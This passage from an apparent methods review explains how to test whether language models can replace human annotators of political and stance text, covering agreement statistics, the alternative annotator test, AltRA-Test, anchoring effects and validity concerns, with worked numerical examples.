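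A study with only one annotator can't compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Oded (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, used one trained annotator to label 1,057 Reddit comments on the war in Gaza as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. GPT-4o mini matched 87% of these labels, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.80 if the model used each label about as often as the annotator did. Oded then trained a small classifier on the model's labels and applied it to 2.7 million comments. Two people might agree on about 87% of the comments, or on many more. The annotator's labels may also reflect one person's reading of sarcasm and blame, which another annotator familiar with the conflict might not share.

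Similar kappa scores can also hide differences in which replies are hard to label. Alnasser and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to label all their replies and compared its labels with one expert's on 320 of them. On the question of what happened to the disputed claim, the model's kappa with the expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between the two experts. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the codebook's fine distinctions. But where the two experts agreed, the model matched them on only 31 of 69 replies (44.9%). If the same replies were hard for the model and the experts, the model should have matched them more often here. Merging "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced" raised the match to 85%, so the model mostly differed from the experts in where it drew the line between neighbouring labels.

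A model can also agree with a person more than people agree with each other. When labelling whose authority a reply relies on, the model had a kappa of 0.78 with the first expert, compared with 0.56 between the experts. The two figures come from samples of different sizes, so part of the gap may be chance, but such results are also expected when a model consistently gives the most common reading. Suppose there are two labels, and each person independently gives the most common reading of a text 80% of the time. Two people then agree on 68% of texts (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always gives the most common reading agrees with each person on 80%. The model scores higher because it never gives the less common reading, even when that reading is defensible.

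### Fourteen political science tasks

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* is the broadest test of this measure on political text. It covers one concept, such as negative campaigning, gun control or emotive rhetoric, from each of 14 published studies, 13 of them from three leading political science journals. Three doctoral students in political science, who are also the paper's authors, labelled 100 texts drawn at random from each study's collection. They marked each text yes or no without discussing any of them. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the same texts in the same way, using the same codebooks.

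Agreement between the students varied widely by concept. Their alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where it was unclear whether routine parliamentary thanks and praise should count. Only three of the 14 concepts reached 0.67. Some alphas were low partly because the label was rare. The students agreed on 90% of texts for commercial diplomacy and only 72% for gun control, yet their alpha was lower for commercial diplomacy (0.37) than for gun control (0.41).

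The researchers then split the studies into two groups of seven by human agreement.

| | Higher human agreement | Lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and people, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Texts that split the three people | 135 of 700 | 260 of 700 |
| Model matches a person when the other two people agree | 89% | 81% |
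| Model matches a person when the other two people disagree | 66% | 65% |

Except for Mistral 7B, the weakest and oldest model, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. In the group with lower agreement, they did at least as well as the people. The last two rows split the texts by whether two of the three annotators agreed, and compare the models with the third. Agreement falls by 16 to 23 points on texts that people disagree about, so many of the models' apparent errors are on texts where a person would often be counted as wrong too.

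Models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided people. The researchers measured this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With 13 models, a 12–1 split gives 0.14 and an 11–2 split gives 0.26. When the three people agreed, the average was 0.075 in the first group and 0.085 in the second, compared with 0.250 and 0.239 when they did not. A researcher can therefore run several models on every text and treat disagreement as a warning that the text is ambiguous. The researchers also use this disagreement to put bounds on a study's estimates.

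Experts also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. For climate security and World Bank fiscal policy, the researchers recruited five specialists with doctorates in political science, who labelled 20 texts on their own topic. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, the same rates as the students. With two labels, 60% is not far above the 50% expected from random labelling.

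The signal misses some texts. On the half of the texts where the models agreed most, they agreed with one another 99% of the time but with the specialists only about 90%. Kohli's nine models also shared some mistakes. Reviewing only the texts on which the models disagree would miss these errors, so a random sample of the remaining texts needs human labels too.

#### Crowd workers

The researchers also recruited 165 American crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study, again half easy and half hard for the models. The workers disagreed more on the texts that divided the models, with an average Gini impurity of 0.38 compared with 0.24 on the easy ones. But they agreed with the students less than the models did, with an average alpha over the 14 studies of 0.20 for a crowd worker and 0.33 for a model. The models had the higher alpha in 11 studies. These figures are lower than those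 for the full samples because half the texts were chosen to be hard.

The result extends Gilardi and colleagues' 2023 finding that ChatGPT beat crowd workers, without assuming that any one person's label is right. It also suggests that crowd workers are a poor standard for judging models, because their agreement with one another is easy to match.

#### Rewriting a codebook

One task asked whether advice to US presidents during Cold War crises was mainly about the adversary's politics or about military matters. Alpha between the three students was only 0.27, but it rose to 0.64 after one of them wrote a clearer codebook and all three labelled the same texts again. Most of the recent models also improved, and several reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because small models are less able to follow longer instructions.

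Some of the students' gain may come from practice, because they had seen the texts before and one of them had written the new rules. The crowd workers' results are better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned different people to the old and new codebooks. Workers using the new codebook disagreed significantly less with each other, with a Gini impurity of 0.29 compared with 0.42 for the old one. They also agreed with the students more often, 66% of the time compared with 60%, but with 20 texts that difference could be chance. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The paper describes clearer definitions and rules, but the two versions in its appendix have the same definition and rules, and the main visible addition is four example texts.

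A separate test supports the value of written rules. The researchers tested all 64 combinations of six optional prompt parts on seven open models. Classification rules raised agreement with the students most, by about 3 percentage points, while a role instruction added about 1 point. Both effects are small compared with the difference in agreement between a vague concept and a clear one.

#### How far the result goes

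The students were not trained for the tasks and deliberately did not discuss difficult cases, so that they would have no more information than the models. This makes the comparison fair but sets a low standard for the models. The researchers concede that a trained coding team would probably agree more, and their result doesn't show that models would match such a team. The students labelled independently of one another, but they knew what they hoped to find.

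They tried to address this with outside labels. In three of the 14 studies, the students disagreed with the original annotators no more than with one another. Three further tasks used codebooks written by other researchers. In sorting sentences from party manifestos into economic, social or neither, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the six original annotators, compared with 0.45 among the annotators themselves. On nostalgia in manifestos, GPT-5.5 reached 0.54, compared with 0.56 among the original annotators. On political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original labels better (0.64 and 0.67) than the students did (0.46). That dataset has been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the labels.

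Each study's sample of 100 texts is small, especially in the four studies where fewer than 14 texts are positive, so the averages over seven studies are more dependable than the alpha for any one concept. All the tasks had two labels except two of the three extra ones, and none was a standard stance task with Favor, Against and Neutral. A model that matched people on average here may not match them on a new target, and the averages don't replace a formal check on a researcher's own texts, such as the alternative annotator test.

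### When agreement is low for everyone

Matching human annotators is a weak achievement if they barely agree with each other. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on evaluative language in TED talks. Annotators decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it was a feeling, a judgement of people's behaviour, or an appreciation of things. After a semester of training, 24 linguistics students labelled 22 talks in pairs. A senior researcher and three models each labelled the same 440 of these sentences. The table shows alpha averaged over the talks' subject areas.

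| | Evaluative or not | Feelings | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 and senior researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 and senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large and senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

On the three categories, every model agreed with the senior researcher more closely than the students did. Imamovic and colleagues still conclude that agreement is too low to train a classifier on either the human or the model labels.

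The comparison is slightly unfair to the students because their second row covers two students and the researcher together, so it includes disagreement between the students, while each model's row covers only that model and the researcher. If a three-way alpha is roughly the average of its pairs, a single student's agreement with the researcher was about 0.26 for feelings, 0.15 for judgement and 0.28 for appreciation, so the models still lead. But the models also benefited from their prompt, which Imamovic and colleagues chose from three versions by comparing the results with the researcher's own labels on separate sentences. The models' lead may only show that the prompt captures the researcher's habits.

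Much of the low agreement had to do with the instructions. When a speaker called the past hundred years "weird", one student took this as appreciation and another as judgement. Other sentences contained two evaluations, and each student labelled a different one. The codebook didn't say whether to label what the words state or what they imply. Imamovic and colleagues recommend that annotators mark the exact words behind each label, which would show when two people are labelling different things.

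The r/NeutralPolitics results are more encouraging but not conclusive. Togay and colleagues report that the best models perform about as well as highly trained annotators. The annotators had an alpha of 0.48 for choosing among 138 targets, and the best model, OpenAI's o3 with examples and target descriptions, reached an F1 of 0.76 for the target and 0.87 for stance. But alpha and F1 measure different things, and the posts were different too. The 200 test posts came only from the 385 on which both annotators had agreed about target and stance, so the annotators would score close to 100% on them. An expert also checked these posts. The test set has equal numbers of each stance, which makes the rare stances easier to score than in ordinary threads.

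In a smaller but more relevant check, on 20 posts where the annotators had disagreed, o3 matched an expert's label on 12, gave a reasonable alternative on 3 and was wrong on 5. When it was wrong, it tended to infer a stance from weak cues. For example, it labelled a question about why Democrats neglect campaign finance reform as Against the party, but the reference label was Neutral. Human annotators also disagreed most about Neutral. A full test would measure o3's agreement with each annotator on all 1,084 posts and compare it with the agreement between the annotators.

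### Reliability and validity

Kappa and alpha measure reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give the same result. They do not measure validity, which is whether the measurements capture the intended concept. Random errors make a measure unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid. For example, if all the annotators labelled cheerful posts Favor and gloomy posts Against, alpha would be near 1, but the labels would measure sentiment instead of stance.

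Raising agreement can make labels less valid. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* points out that anyone can replicate a keyword count exactly, but keywords usually capture a concept badly. Similarly, a codebook that tells annotators to answer no in every unclear case raises agreement, but it puts all the unclear texts in one category. Aroyo and Welty objected to ever longer guidelines for the same reason.

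Chehbouni and colleagues apply this distinction to language models as judges. They note that researchers usually justify using a model by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. This check, called convergent validity, only works if the human scores are themselves valid, and often they aren't. Reviews of language evaluation have found vague or missing definitions, and annotators who understood a criterion differently from the researchers who set it. The instructions given to models often differ from those given to annotators. For a standard test of summaries, Chehbouni and colleagues found that one paper gave its model a new definition of "fluency", another gave none, and a third copied the original definition but confused the term with a speech disorder.

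Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the problem is worst for contested concepts such as hate speech or political affiliation, because people disagree about what the concept covers. A measure has content validity if it covers all the relevant parts of a concept, and no agreement score can establish this when the parts themselves are in dispute. For example, two annotators and a model may all agree that criticising immigration policy counts as hostility to immigrants, but this depends on how hostility is defined, and a reader with a different definition would reject all three labels. Chehbouni and colleagues also note that correlations with human scores can look inflated when people are very uncertain, which is when a researcher most needs a dependable check.

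*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* argues that because nobody can observe a concept like "moral rhetoric" directly, evidence of validity has to come from several sources, and careful human reading is one of the best. It also argues that if models agree with people as well as people agree with one another, and struggle with the same texts, they probably use similar information. This is a good argument for treating models and people alike, but both can still be wrong. In the seven studies with lower agreement, the models matched people whose own alpha averaged 0.28, so the tasks were not defined well enough for either to measure the concepts reliably.

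So a researcher needs two thresholds, one for how the model compares with people and one for how well people agree at all. Even then, agreement should be only part of the evidence. Chehbouni and colleagues list several other kinds of validity, which suggest checks that a stance study can run:

- Discriminant validity is whether the labels pick up a different concept. A researcher can check whether the stance label changes when a rewritten post is angrier but takes the same position.
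- Predictive validity is whether the labels predict something related. Accounts labelled Favor should be more likely to endorse the candidate later.
- Hypothesis validity is whether the labels fit what is already known, for example that party officials mostly support their own party's bills.

A model's written explanation is weak evidence, because it can look plausible when it is wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues found that researchers who examined these explanations checked whether the explanations were coherent or consistent, but not whether they reflected how the model reached its answer.

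### Majority labels and the spread of readings

Most benchmarks combine several annotators' labels into one by majority vote. This removes careless errors, but it also removes minority readings. Suppose 30% of careful readers would label a post Against and 70% would label it Favor. Three annotators will all choose Favor about a third of the time (0.7³), so the dataset will often show no disagreement. If a study had 100 such posts and a large group labelled each one, the majority label would be Favor every time, and the study would report no opposition even though about 30% of the readings were Against. When the minority readers share a background, the vote removes the same group's view each time.

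Majority labels also make models look better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that alpha rose by 0.08 on average when a model was compared with the majority of the three students instead of with each student. It rose by 0.07 when the majority of the models was compared with each student. Reporting a model's agreement with the majority next to the agreement between individual people therefore gives the model an unearned advantage. The researchers warn that higher agreement with a majority doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

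Comparing the model's labels with the full distribution of human labels avoids this. Plank describes cross-entropy as one measure. A simpler one is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each label. Suppose ten people label a post 6 Favor, 3 Against and 1 Neutral. A model that answers Favor in all ten runs has a distance of 0.4, while a model that answers 5 Favor, 4 Against and 1 Neutral has a distance of 0.1. Majority scoring would mark both as correct because Favor is the most common answer in each case.

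Comparing a model's distribution of labels with the annotators' distribution requires many labels per text. With ten annotators, an observed share of 60% has a standard error of about 15 points, so even a perfect model would differ somewhat from the observed distribution. The distance between two random halves of the annotators gives a human baseline for this comparison, just as human-human alpha does for single labels.

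The 14 political science tasks offer some evidence on whether models reproduce this spread. The published figures imply that pairs of students disagreed on about 19% of texts and pairs of models on about 14%, even though the three doctoral students came from one university and the 13 models from six companies. The gap was small for the seven clearer concepts (13% and 12%) but larger for the vaguer ones (25% and 15%), where several readings are more defensible. This fits the warning by Chehbouni and colleagues that replacing people with models, which tend to agree more with one another, can discard disagreement worth keeping. But some of the students' extra disagreement may come from mistakes, which a model should not reproduce.

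Running one model repeatedly is a worse substitute for many readers than rewording its prompt. The researchers ran seven open models ten times on every text, at a temperature of 1.0 to allow some randomness. GPT-OSS changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the students and 11% of the others. The larger Gemma 3 changed its label on only 2% of the divisive texts, and Qwen2.5-7B did no better, so a steady answer from these models doesn't mean a text is clear. Across repeated runs, three of the seven models varied more on the divisive texts than on the others. Across 64 versions of the prompt, six did. These tests show that a model's answers vary on roughly the texts that divide people, but not that 30% of its answers will be Against when 30% of people's are.

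### When annotators see the model's label first

All these comparisons assume that the human labels are independent of the model's. This assumption fails when people only check labels the model has suggested, a practice Munir and colleagues warn about, because the suggestion pulls their answers towards it, an effect called anchoring.

Showing annotators the model's label before they choose their own can inflate agreement scores. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and a person working alone would agree with the model on 70% of posts, for a kappa of 0.40. If the person sees the model's label first and accepts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 85% and kappa to 0.70, though neither the model nor the person has become better at judging the posts.

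Showing annotators a model's suggested labels also raises their agreement with each other. If two people depart from the model's labels independently, they agree on 58% of posts when working alone (kappa 0.16) and on about 75% after both have seen the suggestions (kappa 0.49). Adding a second checker therefore doesn't reveal the suggestions' influence, since both people have moved towards the same label. The resulting dataset looks more reliable, and any model similar to the one that made the suggestions will score well on it.

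Some researchers take precautions to keep human labels independent. Togay and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to find political posts with a balance of stances, but hid its labels from the annotators. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, the second annotator saw neither the first annotator's labels nor the model's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disabled copying and pasting in its test with crowd workers, to make it harder for them to submit a chatbot's answers as their own. None of these studies measured how much the labels would have changed without the precautions.

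Hiding the labels also doesn't correct for selection. If the filter wrongly judged a post to be non-political, no annotator saw it, so the error doesn't appear in the test results. Annotators could label a sample of the rejected posts to estimate how many political posts the filter missed.

Staged pipelines may increase the risk of anchoring, because they can produce an argument along with the label, as MSME's judge does. A checker who reads three confident expert analyses before the post may be swayed more than one who sees only the word "Against". It is safest for people to label each post before they read the analyses. If that is too slow for the whole dataset, a researcher can randomly choose a few hundred posts for people to label without any suggestion, and have other people check the model's labels on the same posts. The difference between the two sets of labels measures the anchoring,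 and only the first set should be used to measure the model's agreement with people.

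## Testing whether a model may stand in for an annotator

An F1 of 0.6 against the reference labels, or a kappa of 0.5 with a human annotator, isn't enough to decide whether a model can label the remaining posts, because a good score on one task can be a poor one on another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes or no by comparing the model with a person doing the same job. GPT-4o passed it on a task where it matched the majority label for only 38% of items, and failed on one where it matched 68%. The first task was sorting word pairs into 16 kinds of relation, on which two people agreed only a third of the time.

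### The alternative annotator test, step by step

At least three people label a random sample of posts, and the model labels the same posts. The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, then has six steps:

1. Set one annotator aside. Score the model on each post by the share of the remaining annotators whose label it matches.
2. Score the set-aside annotator in the same way.
3. Compute two advantage probabilities: the share of posts on which the model scores at least as high as the person, and the share on which the person scores at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both.
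4. Subtract the model's share from the person's, and use a paired t-test to check whether the gap is smaller than an allowance, ε, for the higher cost of human labels.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Compute the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the model beat. The model passes if the rate is at least one half.

Suppose two annotators label a post Favor, a third labels it Against, and the model labels it Favor. With the third annotator set aside, the model matches both remaining annotators and scores 1, while the third annotator scores 0. With either of the others set aside, the remaining two disagree, so the model and the set-aside annotator each match one of them and score 0.5.

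The test statistic is:

t = (mean gap − ε) / (s / √n)

Suppose three people and a model label 100 posts, and the figures are the same whichever person is set aside. The model does at least as well as the person on 88 posts, and the person does at least as well as the model on 90. So they tie on 78 posts, the person does better on 12, and the model does better on 10. The mean gap in the person's favour is 0.02. The standard deviation of the post-by-post differences, s, is 0.47, and s / √n is 0.047, where n is the number of posts.

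| | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| t | −1.70 | −2.76 |
| p-value for each annotator | 0.046 | 0.003 |
| Highest p-value allowed after correction | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Winning rate | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Result | fail | pass |

The correction is the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5%. With three annotators, it divides 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, which gives 0.027. The smallest p-value must be below a third of that, the next below two-thirds, and the largest below all of it. If a larger p-value meets its limit, the smaller ones count as wins too, so three equal p-values only need to be below 0.027. Without the correction, the model would have passed at ε = 0.10.

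With the same proportions on 200 posts, t at ε = 0.10 would be −2.41 and the model would pass. A model can therefore fail because the sample is too small rather than because it is worse than the annotators. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 posts were usually enough at ε = 0.2, and 100 to 150 at ε = 0.1. The t-test needs at least 30 posts.

The measure for comparing models is the average advantage probability, which is the model's share from step 3 averaged over the annotators. In the example it is 0.88. The winning rate is too coarse, since with three annotators it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. However, 0.88 looks better than it is, because 78 of those 88 posts are ties, and it means little without the person's figure of 0.90 for comparison.

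### Choosing ε

In the example, the failing and passing tests differ only in ε, the largest net share of posts on which the model may do worse than the person. At ε = 0.15, a model that does worse on a net 14 posts in 100 would still pass if the sample were large enough. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given what it costs, though it may still be worse than a person.

Calderon and colleagues suggest setting ε to 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled, such as trained workers or undergraduates, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They set it highest for experts because expert labels cost more and are more reliable. They advise a smaller ε when the annotators agree poorly, and accept any value a researcher can justify, taking into account the consequences of a mistake.

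That last consideration deserves more weight than the rule of thumb gives it. A mislabelled post does no less harm to a study when experts are expensive, yet the rule allows the model the most errors when the human labels are best. The choice of ε also has a large effect on the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, almost everything passed above 0.3, and below 0.05 the models failed on all but one dataset. A researcher should therefore fix ε before seeing any results, and also report the smallest value at which the model passes, which is about 0.11 in the example.

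### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, and small Llama and Mistral models. With instructions alone, at least one model passed the test for eight datasets. With four worked examples added to the prompt, at least one model also passed for a ninth, which is about the quality of summaries. No model passed for the tenth, which involves choosing the better chatbot conversation.

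The dataset closest to contested political text has 22 yes/no questions about how news articles frame climate change, such as whether the story contains a moral message. Four trained annotators with backgrounds in social and political science answered them and agreed with a kappa of 0.57. At ε = 0.15, the GPT and Gemini models beat all four annotators, Llama beat two and Mistral beat one.

Results for a whole dataset can hide differences between its questions. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour, but most failed on the shape of the border and on asymmetry. Each question in a codebook therefore needs its own test.

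Calderon and colleagues also compared prompting methods on five of the datasets. Worked examples raised the average advantage probability in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for step-by-step reasoning brought no similar gain and made results worse in 45% of cases. A majority vote over several models and prompts did no better than worked examples alone, which fits the evidence that models share many of their errors.

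### Rare labels, a single expert and minority readings

A model can pass the alt-test by just repeating the most common label. In the summary dataset, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral gave 97% of them the top score and beat all three experts, although its scores correlated only 0.10 with theirs.

To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues weight each post by the inverse of how common its majority label is. If 10 of 100 posts are Favor, each Favor post gets a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 1.1, so the two groups count equally. This weighting reduces the effective sample size, so those 100 posts carry about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. A study of a rare stance therefore needs many more labelled posts than the usual 50 to 100.

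Another version of the test suits a study with only one expert. The researcher recruits non-experts and compares the model and each non-expert with the expert's labels. The result shows whether the model or a cheaper person should label the remaining posts. Oded's study of Reddit comments on Gaza, which relied on one trained annotator, could have used it. This version doesn't measure whether another expert would agree with the first, and the model can pass easily if the non-experts are weak.

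For subjective tasks such as hate speech, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to posts that a single annotator flagged, to particular labels, or to particular annotators. Suppose two annotators each have a weight of 1, and a third, who belongs to the group that the posts target, has a weight of 3. If only the third annotator flags a post, and one of the others is set aside, a model that flags it scores 0.75 and a model that doesn't scores 0.25. The weights also apply to the winning rate. A model that beats the first two annotators but loses to the third has a winning rate of 2/5 and fails, but with equal weights it would have 2/3 and pass. Because the weights can decide the result, a researcher has to choose and publish them beforehand, as with ε.

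### When a pass means little

Poor annotators are inconsistent, which adds noise to the alt-test, so the model needs more posts to pass. But they are also easier to beat. Calderon and colleagues found in simulations that a model much more accurate than the annotators passed even at ε = 0. They recommend always reporting human agreement and, when it is low, using an ε below 0.1 and labelling more posts.

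That advice only partly solves the problem. If the annotators and the model all chose between two labels by tossing coins, the expected gap between them would be zero, which is below any positive ε. A few hundred posts would usually be enough for the coin-tossing model to pass at ε = 0.10, and labelling more would make a pass more likely. The test therefore still needs a minimum level of human agreement, even when ε is small.

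In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of the internal workings of language models, three people and a model labelled 58 items. Kappa was 0.29 among the people and 0.44 between the model and the people, and the model beat all three annotators at ε = 0.1. The model was a reasonable substitute for these annotators, but their labels were a weak standard because they agreed only weakly with each other.

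The test also depends on which items annotators choose to label. In *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students labelled sets of 74 and 72 items and could discard any they felt unable to judge. With contested text, this would tend to remove the posts where it is most doubtful that a model can stand in for an annotator.

A pass means less when many models and prompts were tried and only the one that passed was kept. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading student answers, tested about 56 combinations of model and prompt for each of 103 grading criteria. At least one combination passed on 90 of the criteria, but only 2,423 of the 5,787 combinations passed overall. Some of the chosen combinations may have passed by luck, so they should pass again on new texts.

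#### A shared outlook

If all the annotators come from one political or social group, the alt-test measures how well the model fits that group. A model that shares the group's blind spots scores higher than one that avoids them. Adding annotators from the same group makes the result more precise but does not remove this bias.

The scoring also favours the majority, and Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the annotators' majority label gets the highest possible score. Suppose five people label 100 posts and agree on 80 of them. The fifth person finds the other 20 hostile, and the other four find them harmless. A model that follows the majority gets a perfect average advantage probability but labels none of those 20 posts hostile. A model that follows the fifth person scores 0.25 on each of those posts, while each of the other four people scores 0.75. The model loses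 to all four and fails the test. If the fifth person is the only one who recognises a slur, the test has rejected the more useful model.

With only three annotators, a model that copied one of them exactly would always pass the test, because its labels would match a person in the remaining pair whenever either of the other two is set aside. Three people are enough to run the test, but too few to show whether a model reflects a group or one person's habits.

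### Tests of group agreement

The alt-test works only if each annotator labels a good number of the posts. Crowd workers often label only a few each, and many published datasets don't identify the annotators. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, which 11 of the paper's 20 datasets didn't meet. The researcher instead checks whether agreement within a group of annotators falls when the model replaces one of them.

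He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replace each person in turn with the model and recompute Krippendorff's alpha for the group. The model passes if alpha neither rises nor falls by more than a set margin. A model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). The second result means that the data couldn't show the model to be equivalent to people, which doesn't prove that it differs from them.

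A model fails the Statistical Turing Test if it lowers agreement too much or raises it too much. The upper limit is a drawback if the model is more accurate than the people, but it is useful on contested text, where unusually consistent labels may have lost real variation. The test needs two separate groups of annotators to set its margin, and Omar and colleagues note that He and colleagues don't recommend how strict to make it.

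#### How AltRA-Test works

AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per post, from any annotators. The program repeats these steps, 300 times in the main experiments:

1. Draw a new sample of posts from the labelled set, allowing repeats.
2. Draw three human labels for each post.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random.
4. Compute alpha for both panels, and subtract the human alpha from the mixed one.
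5. Add the margin, 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), to the difference.

The model passes if the result is above zero in about 95% of the repetitions. The margin lets disagreement grow by at most 10%, so it is wider when people agree less. For larger panels, the margin shrinks in proportion because a single label has less influence.

This margin is more generous than it looks because one of the three pairs in a mixed panel is still two people, and their agreement partly hides the model's disagreement. The table shows how low the model's agreement with people can be within this margin if it uses each label as often as they do.

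| Human alpha | Lowest acceptable alpha for the mixed panel | Model's own alpha with people at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. At an alpha of 0.2, a model whose labels agree with people's only slightly more than chance could pass, given enough posts. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05.

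#### What the simulations and real data show

Omar and colleagues gave every item in their main simulation a true label and controlled how often the people and the model got it wrong. With 200 items and four labels, AltRA-Test passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. It passed 88% of the better models with 100 items, and 82% with 200 items and two labels. When the tests wrongly passed the same share of worse models, AltRA-Test passed more of the better ones than the alt-test or a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test.

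When the simulated people tended to make the same mistake and the model didn't, 91% of the better models passed, compared with 100% when the model shared the tendency. In the same setting, the alt-test at ε = 0.1 passed 18% of the worse models. A biased reference group can therefore lead to better models failing and worse models passing.

On the real data, Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step prompts, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Voting over three prompts, which had helped the 2024 models little, gave 83 passes, the most of any single method. The dataset mattered more than the prompt. All 11 text models passed on restaurant ratings, and none passed on hate speech, although people agreed reasonably well there (alpha 0.53).

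Only one dataset, a set of photographs with established labels, had known answers to check the test's results against. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer, but contested text often doesn't have one.

AltRA-Test and the alt-test often gave different results on the datasets that suit both. The table shows how many of the 11 text models passed each test, using each model's best prompt and ε = 0.1 for the alt-test.

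| Text dataset | Human alpha | Alt-test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 9 | 4 |
| Irony | 0.20 | 0 | 9 |
| Quality of prompts | 0.37 | 5 | 8 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 6 | 2 |
| Abuse aimed at chatbots | 0.71 | 4 | 3 |
| Restaurant ratings | 0.72 | 11 | 11 |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The tests disagreed in 26 of 94 cases, counting the image and audio datasets. The largest differences were on irony and conversational safety, where people agree least. Each irony annotator labelled only some of the posts, which probably left the alt-test with too little data per person. Nobody knows which test is right in these cases, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

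#### Testing each group separately

Like the alt-test, AltRA-Test favours models that agree with the majority. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators who read the same texts differently. A model that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group was dominant, even if it made fewer errors than the annotators. A model that followed the large group could pass even if it made somewhat more errors than they did.

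Their remedy is to run the test within each group. They divided the safety dataset's 123 annotators into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. These failures were all narrow, and a model is likely to fail one of 13 tests by chance, so they are a reason to collect more labels from those annotators, not proof of bias.

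If a dataset doesn't record groups, a researcher can use a two-sided version of AltRA-Test, which also fails a model that raises agreement too much. This version needs far more data. In simulations with a model exactly as accurate as the people, the model passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. All these versions use one model label per text. Omar and colleagues leave for later work a test of whether the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of people's.

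### Testing a stance pipeline

A researcher can run any of these tests on a staged pipeline by treating its final label as one annotator's. Zhang and colleagues scored MSME, and Lan and colleagues scored COLA, against one reference label per text, which can't show whether either pipeline could replace a person. The individual human labels for the 2016 tweets, where they survive, would be enough for AltRA-Test, but the organisers left out the tweets that divided people most.

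Passing on one target also doesn't show that a model would pass on another. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately, correcting for all the comparisons together, and reporting the number of domains passed. For MSME's 13 targets, three annotators and 100 posts per target would require 3,900 human labels and 39 comparisons. If all the p-values were equal, the largest that would count as significant would fall from 0.027 to about 0.012. The model in the worked example would still pass at ε = 0.15 if every target gave the same figures, but a slightly weaker model could pass when tested on a single target and fail when tested on all 13.

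## From labels to findings: how labelling errors change conclusions, and how they are corrected

Researchers usually go on to use stance labels to estimate a share, compare two groups or follow a trend. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pass the alternative annotator test, which checks whether it is good enough to replace an annotator, and still lead to wrong conclusions. The conclusions depend on which texts the model mislabels, and that depends partly on the model and the prompt wording, both of which another researcher could reasonably have chosen differently.

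### The same text, a different label

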